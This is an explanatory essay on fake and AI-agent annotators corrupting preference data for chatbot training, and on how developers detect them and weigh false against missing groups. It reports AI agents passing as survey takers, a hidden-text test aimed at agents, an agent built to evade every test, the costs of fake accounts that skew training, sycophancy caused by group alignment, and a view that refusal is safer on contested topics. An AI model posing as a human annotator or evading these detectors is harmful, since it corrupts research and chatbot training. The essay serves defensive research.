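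Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that monitors its users over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood points out that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool.

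In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 ways of detecting AI on 211 people who took a survey in person, then kept the five that caught AI agents and rarely flagged humans. One measured typing patterns, and another hid instructions in transparent text that an AI agent reads but a person doesn't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

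The five tests caught every commercial agent that ran with simple instructions and all six agents built by experts who hadn't seen the survey. They never caught an agent whose designer knew the tests in advance. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues consider such an agent an unlikely threat because it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. That loss would deter someone who wants to make money, but not necessarily a saboteur, who could run 100 fake annotators, enough to match group B, for about $620 on a survey of similar length.

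The tests may also miss real people who ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. That figure doesn't show how many used AI, but it suggests that a low rate of autonomous agents is only partly reassuring. The most effective single test checks typing patterns, so it doesn't work for tasks that only require clicks.

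Careful recruitment can limit fraud before any filter is needed. According to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, the center invites people at randomly chosen home addresses and gives each person one account. A cheat on this panel could earn about $22 a month, while five fake accounts that each completed 200 open surveys a day at $1 per survey could earn $30,000 a month.

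### Finding people who copy an AI's choices

Annotators who copy the same AI model agree with one another, so agreement scores make them look reliable. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that gives no credit for agreement an AI model could explain:

1. Have an AI model label the same pairs of answers.
2. Take only the pairs on which the AI chose, say, answer 1.
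3. Measure how often two annotators make the same choice on the same pair.
4. Subtract how often their choices match when each is labelling a different pair from this set.
5. Repeat for the AI's other choices and average the results.

Suppose two genuine annotators each pick answer 1 on 80% of the pairs in step 2, and agree with each other on 80% of them. Their choices on different pairs would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so they would score 0.12 (0.8 − 0.68). Two people who copied the AI would pick answer 1 every time, so their choices would always match in both steps and they would score zero.

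Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, replacing some annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly followed the majority. They measured the chance that a genuine annotator would score higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance was 0.65 for simple agreement, 0.68 for Dawid and Skene's method and 0.85 for the new method. In the worst tenth of trials, it fell to about 0.4 or lower for the older methods, so they ranked cheats above genuine annotators more often than not. For the new method, it was at least 0.77 in nine trials out of ten.

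The method depends on guessing which AI the cheating annotators use. When the developer's labels came from a different model, they often failed to account for much of the agreement caused by copying. The score removes the reward for copying an AI, but it still rewards agreement with other people. On prompts where groups A and B disagree, a member of B who is compared mostly with members of A would score below zero and rank below someone who let a chatbot make every choice.

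## What a false group or a missing group costs

Filters miss some careless annotators and remove some dissenters, so a developer who has recovered several candidate groups still has to act without knowing which are real. A list guaranteed to include every real group must also have room for copies of them. The developer might therefore shape the chatbot around a group that doesn't exist or ignore one that does.

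### Both mistakes in survey research

In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in survey, which recruits volunteers online, whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans who have one rounds to zero, but 12% of respondents who said they were under 30 claimed to. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else.

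Bogus respondents also distort results on serious questions. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, and the news media reported it widely. Pew put the same question to its address-recruited panel and got 3%. On abortion, 48% of under-30s in the opt-in poll wanted it always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, against 23% in Pew's survey. If bogus respondents alone explain that gap, they made up at least 32% of the people claiming to be under 30, and more if some of them didn't give the anti-abortion answer. The real figure may be lower, because opt-in samples can differ from the public in other ways.

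That is far above the overall rate in Pew's 2020 study, where 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% on panels recruited by address. But bogus respondents are concentrated in certain groups. 30% of them said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. Based on the study's totals, bogus respondents gave about 4% of all interviews and about 12% of interviews in which the respondent claimed to be Hispanic.

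They also tended to answer positively rather than at random. Pew Research Center found that 78% of them approved of President Trump and 84% approved of the 2010 health care law, and some wrote "Great product" regardless of the question. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, people who approved of everything still chose the positive one. Annotators who always picked the more enthusiastic answer would form a tight, stable cluster that looked like a value group.

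Impostors can also make a real group look different from what it is. In *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2002) compared American teenagers' school questionnaires with interviews at home. According to MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014), interviews with parents showed that 19% of the teenagers who claimed to be adopted were not. Suppose 10% of honest teenagers, adopted or not, have tried some drug, and 60% of the impostors say they have. The apparent rate among adopted teenagers would then be 19.5%, almost double the true rate. According to *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, a reanalysis without the problematic respondents found several reported differences "substantially overstated" and led to retractions.

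Young adults, Hispanic Americans and adopted teenagers are real groups. A developer's disputed cluster may also be partly real, in which case the best response is to remove the false members and keep the rest.

Suspicion of false answers also does harm. A 2014 article argued that jokers were posing as gay teenagers in surveys. There was some evidence for this, as MPR News reports that 41% of students who claimed to be transgender also claimed to be extremely tall or short. But *Are jokesters screwing up our data on gay teenagers?*, in The Conversation, describes how peer reviewers began to doubt data on sexual minorities in other studies after the 2014 article.

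Screening out jokers may also remove real members of a minority. *Adolescents with same-sex interest* excluded teenagers who reported both suffering from at least six of eight physical problems at school, such as noise and dirt, and brushing their teeth less than once a week. Teenagers who reported same-sex interest were more likely to fail this screen. Perhaps jokers claimed all of these things, or perhaps some gay teenagers really were living in bad conditions. The screen removed at most 1.6% of the boys or girls in any type of school, but that could still be a noticeable part of a small minority.

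### The two mistakes in numbers

Suppose the developer of the 1,000-person project has recovered group A with 250 members, group B with 100, and a false third cluster with 100. Each group's satisfaction with a chatbot is scored from 0 to 1. Assume a given score means the same thing for every group, although preference labels can't establish this.

| Chatbot | Group A | Group B | False group |
|---|---|---|---|
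| P | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both real groups, A and B, are better off with P. But max-min training maximizes the lowest group score, which is 0 for P and 0.4 for Q, so it switches to Q. Every member of A then loses 0.3 and every member of B loses 0.2. Maximizing the average weighted by group size would keep P, which averages 0.58 compared with 0.46 for Q.

Now take two other chatbots and no false group.

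| Chatbot | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the developer counts both groups, max-min and the weighted average both choose S. If the developer discards B as fake, both rules choose R, which gives each member of A 0.1 more than S would and each member of B 0.5 less.

The false group causes a total loss of 95 points, and the missing group causes a total loss of 25. But the largest loss to any one person is smaller with the false group, at 0.3 points compared with 0.5. Other numbers could reverse either comparison. Still, a false group can make almost everyone slightly worse off, while missing a real group mainly harms its members.

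### How to manipulate an average or a minimum

To make the weighted average switch from P to Q, an attacker would need 238 fake accounts with the scores in the table, or 96 if the attacker exaggerated and gave Q a score of 1. Under max-min training, the attacker needs only enough fake accounts to get a candidate onto the list, and after that their number doesn't matter.

Real groups can also manipulate both rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither max-min training nor an existing method based on average welfare is strategyproof, meaning that honest labelling is not always an annotator's best strategy. For example, max-min chooses chatbot S over chatbot R. If group A pretended to get nothing from S, the lowest score for S would be 0, below R's lowest score of 0.1, so max-min would choose R, which A prefers.

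In their example for averages, two annotators each care about a different feature of an answer. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, while answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With honest labels, a wins by a combined score of 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, their apparent score for a drops to zero, and b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first annotator's actual satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls from 0.5 to zero.

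Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the annotators' weights on each feature, because exaggerating a weight that is already above the median doesn't change the median. Under fairly strong assumptions, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the number of labels per person grows. A strategyproof method, which removes the incentive to lie completely, achieves in the worst case no more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of annotators.

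The median would not work well in the 1,000-person project. If A's members give brevity a weight of 2, B's members give it −2 and the 650 random clickers have estimated weights near zero, the median is near zero. A rule that makes lying pointless for each annotator also doesn't stop one person from opening 100 accounts.

The survey of social choice by Halpern and colleagues describes Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together and falls between an average and max-min. If one answer gives two people 2 each and another gives them 3 and 1, the averages are equal, but the products are 4 and 3. Nash welfare is somewhat harder to manipulate than max-min, but the false group in the first table could still force the switch to Q by claiming any score for P below about 0.08.

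### Rewards that match the crowd's splits

A developer can also avoid deciding which groups are real by using the set of pairwise-calibrated rewards that Halpern and colleagues propose, in which the weights match how annotators split on each pair. Their method builds the set one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who picked each answer.
2. For every pair, compare the set's split with the annotators' split.
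3. Train another model on the remaining error, then readjust all the weights.
4. Stop when the error on a separate set of pairs no longer falls.

In theory, the number of models needed is on the order of 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error. For a typical error of ten percentage points, ε is 0.01, which means about 100 models, ignoring constants. In tests on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking, and the gains tapered off around six.

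Outperforming a single ranking is a fairly low bar. On a pair that splits annotators 70/30, a single ranking has to put all its weight on one answer, so its squared error is at least 0.09. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict the 70/30 split, although the last stage of training may still make the split more lopsided.

With a calibrated set, the developer can train one chatbot per reward model and choose one at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight. In the first example, 100 of the 450 recovered annotators favour Q, so users would get Q 22% of the time. The table compares this rule with others, and the last column shows what the third cluster would get if it were real.

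| Rule | Group A | Group B | Third cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Max-min | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random, in proportion to weight | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Each user chooses | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Random selection limits both mistakes. Fake accounts gain influence only in proportion to their number, and a real group that the developer never noticed still gets its share of the answers. But everyone sometimes gets an answer meant for someone else, which is fine for a short story but not for a question about medication. Halpern and colleagues recommend random selection mainly for creative work. On highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

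The guarantee for removing extreme reward models is weak where annotators are divided. Suppose even the best single model disagrees with annotators 25% of the time, and ε is 0.01. The theorem then guarantees that the removed models hold at most half the weight only if the cut-off for "extreme" is set at 115% disagreement, which no model can reach.

Exact proportionality is harder to achieve. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to replace many people's rankings with a few representative ones. It proves that a small set of rankings can't always preserve how people split on every pair of options, even if each side's share is rounded down. A small set can do so if tastes lie along a single line, such as from short answers to long ones, and everyone prefers answers closer to their own ideal.

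A different guarantee can always be met. With k representative rankings, any group that makes up at least 1/k of the population and puts the same set of answers on top gets at least one ranking that also puts those answers on top. With ten rankings, a group of 100 in a population of 1,000 qualifies. With eight, a group would need 125 members, so group B could be left without such a ranking. The number of rankings chosen therefore determines which groups are too small to protect, and a false group of 100 qualifies whenever B does.

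### Letting users choose

In the table, everyone does best when users choose their own chatbot. If no user picks the chatbot built for a false group, the only cost is the money spent on training it. But an attacker could create a false group that approves of dangerous answers and then select its chatbot, so every version needs the same safety limits. Users also can't each choose their own rule on matters that affect other people, such as whether to help somebody write a threatening letter.

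Training a chatbot for a group can have side effects that its users didn't choose. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used survey answers to adapt four small language models to 13 American demographic groups. Direct preference optimization made every group's chatbot better at matching that group's opinions, but the gains were unequal even when groups had the same amount of training data. Before training, the models matched Democrats' opinions better than Republicans', and training roughly doubled the gap.

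The researchers also tested sycophancy, using prompts that gave no clue to the user's identity. The prompts included 200 posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Some chatbots became more flattering or more willing to drop a correct answer under pressure, and others became less so, depending on the group. These groups were demographic, so chatbots built for value groups might behave differently. Still, a developer should test each version for more than how well it matches its group.

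Personalisation may also reinforce what people already believe. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason to offer a small set of chatbots rather than one for each person.

### Asking the disputed cluster

Researchers identified the false adoptees because they had a second source of information. A developer can likewise contact some members of a disputed cluster, confirm who they are and ask them to explain a few of their choices.

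Suppose seven clusters have 100 members each and only one of them is group B, so each has a one in seven chance of being real. Suppose also that 80% of genuine members would take a call and give a sensible explanation, compared with 20% of impostors. Each success quadruples the odds that the cluster is real, and each failure divides them by four. Seven successes in ten calls would raise the odds from 1:6 to about 43:1.

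The calculation assumes the calls are independent, but one attacker behind 100 accounts could prepare for every call. Honest people who value their privacy may also not pick up. If a cluster looks mixed after the calls, the developer can contact the remaining members, remove those who fail and refit the group's reward.

### Which mistake is worse?

Chakraborty and colleagues base max-min training on the egalitarian principle that society should do as well as possible by whoever is worst off. On that view, missing a real group is usually worse than accepting a false one, because it hurts people the chatbot already serves badly. One argument against accepting false groups is that if any cluster that looks like a minority gets a veto, attackers have a reason to create one. False groups can also hurt real minorities, as when a poll makes young people look like Holocaust deniers.

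Whether a possible group deserves protection depends largely on how much others would lose by accommodating it. If a developer is choosing between R and S and counts everyone equally, S has the higher expected total when the probability that group B is real is above 50%. If the developer counts B's losses double, the threshold falls to 25%. If S gave group A 0.79 instead of 0.70, the threshold would be only 5%, even without the extra weight. A cluster with a one in seven chance of being real would then deserve protection, though it would not if S gave A 0.70.

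This arithmetic suggests accommodating doubtful groups when a mistake would do little harm, for instance by offering shorter answers or a religious perspective on request. It also suggests requiring much stronger evidence before giving a group a veto or relaxing a safety rule, since those concessions do more harm if the group is false and are attractive to attackers.

The choice is easier if the developer can contact the annotators, because the developer can accommodate the cluster provisionally while checking whether it is real. With an old or anonymous dataset, that isn't possible, and later feedback may reveal a false group but not a missing one. If a false group makes the chatbot worse for most users, many of them will complain. The members of a missing group may stop using it, and their preferences will then be absent from the next round of data too.
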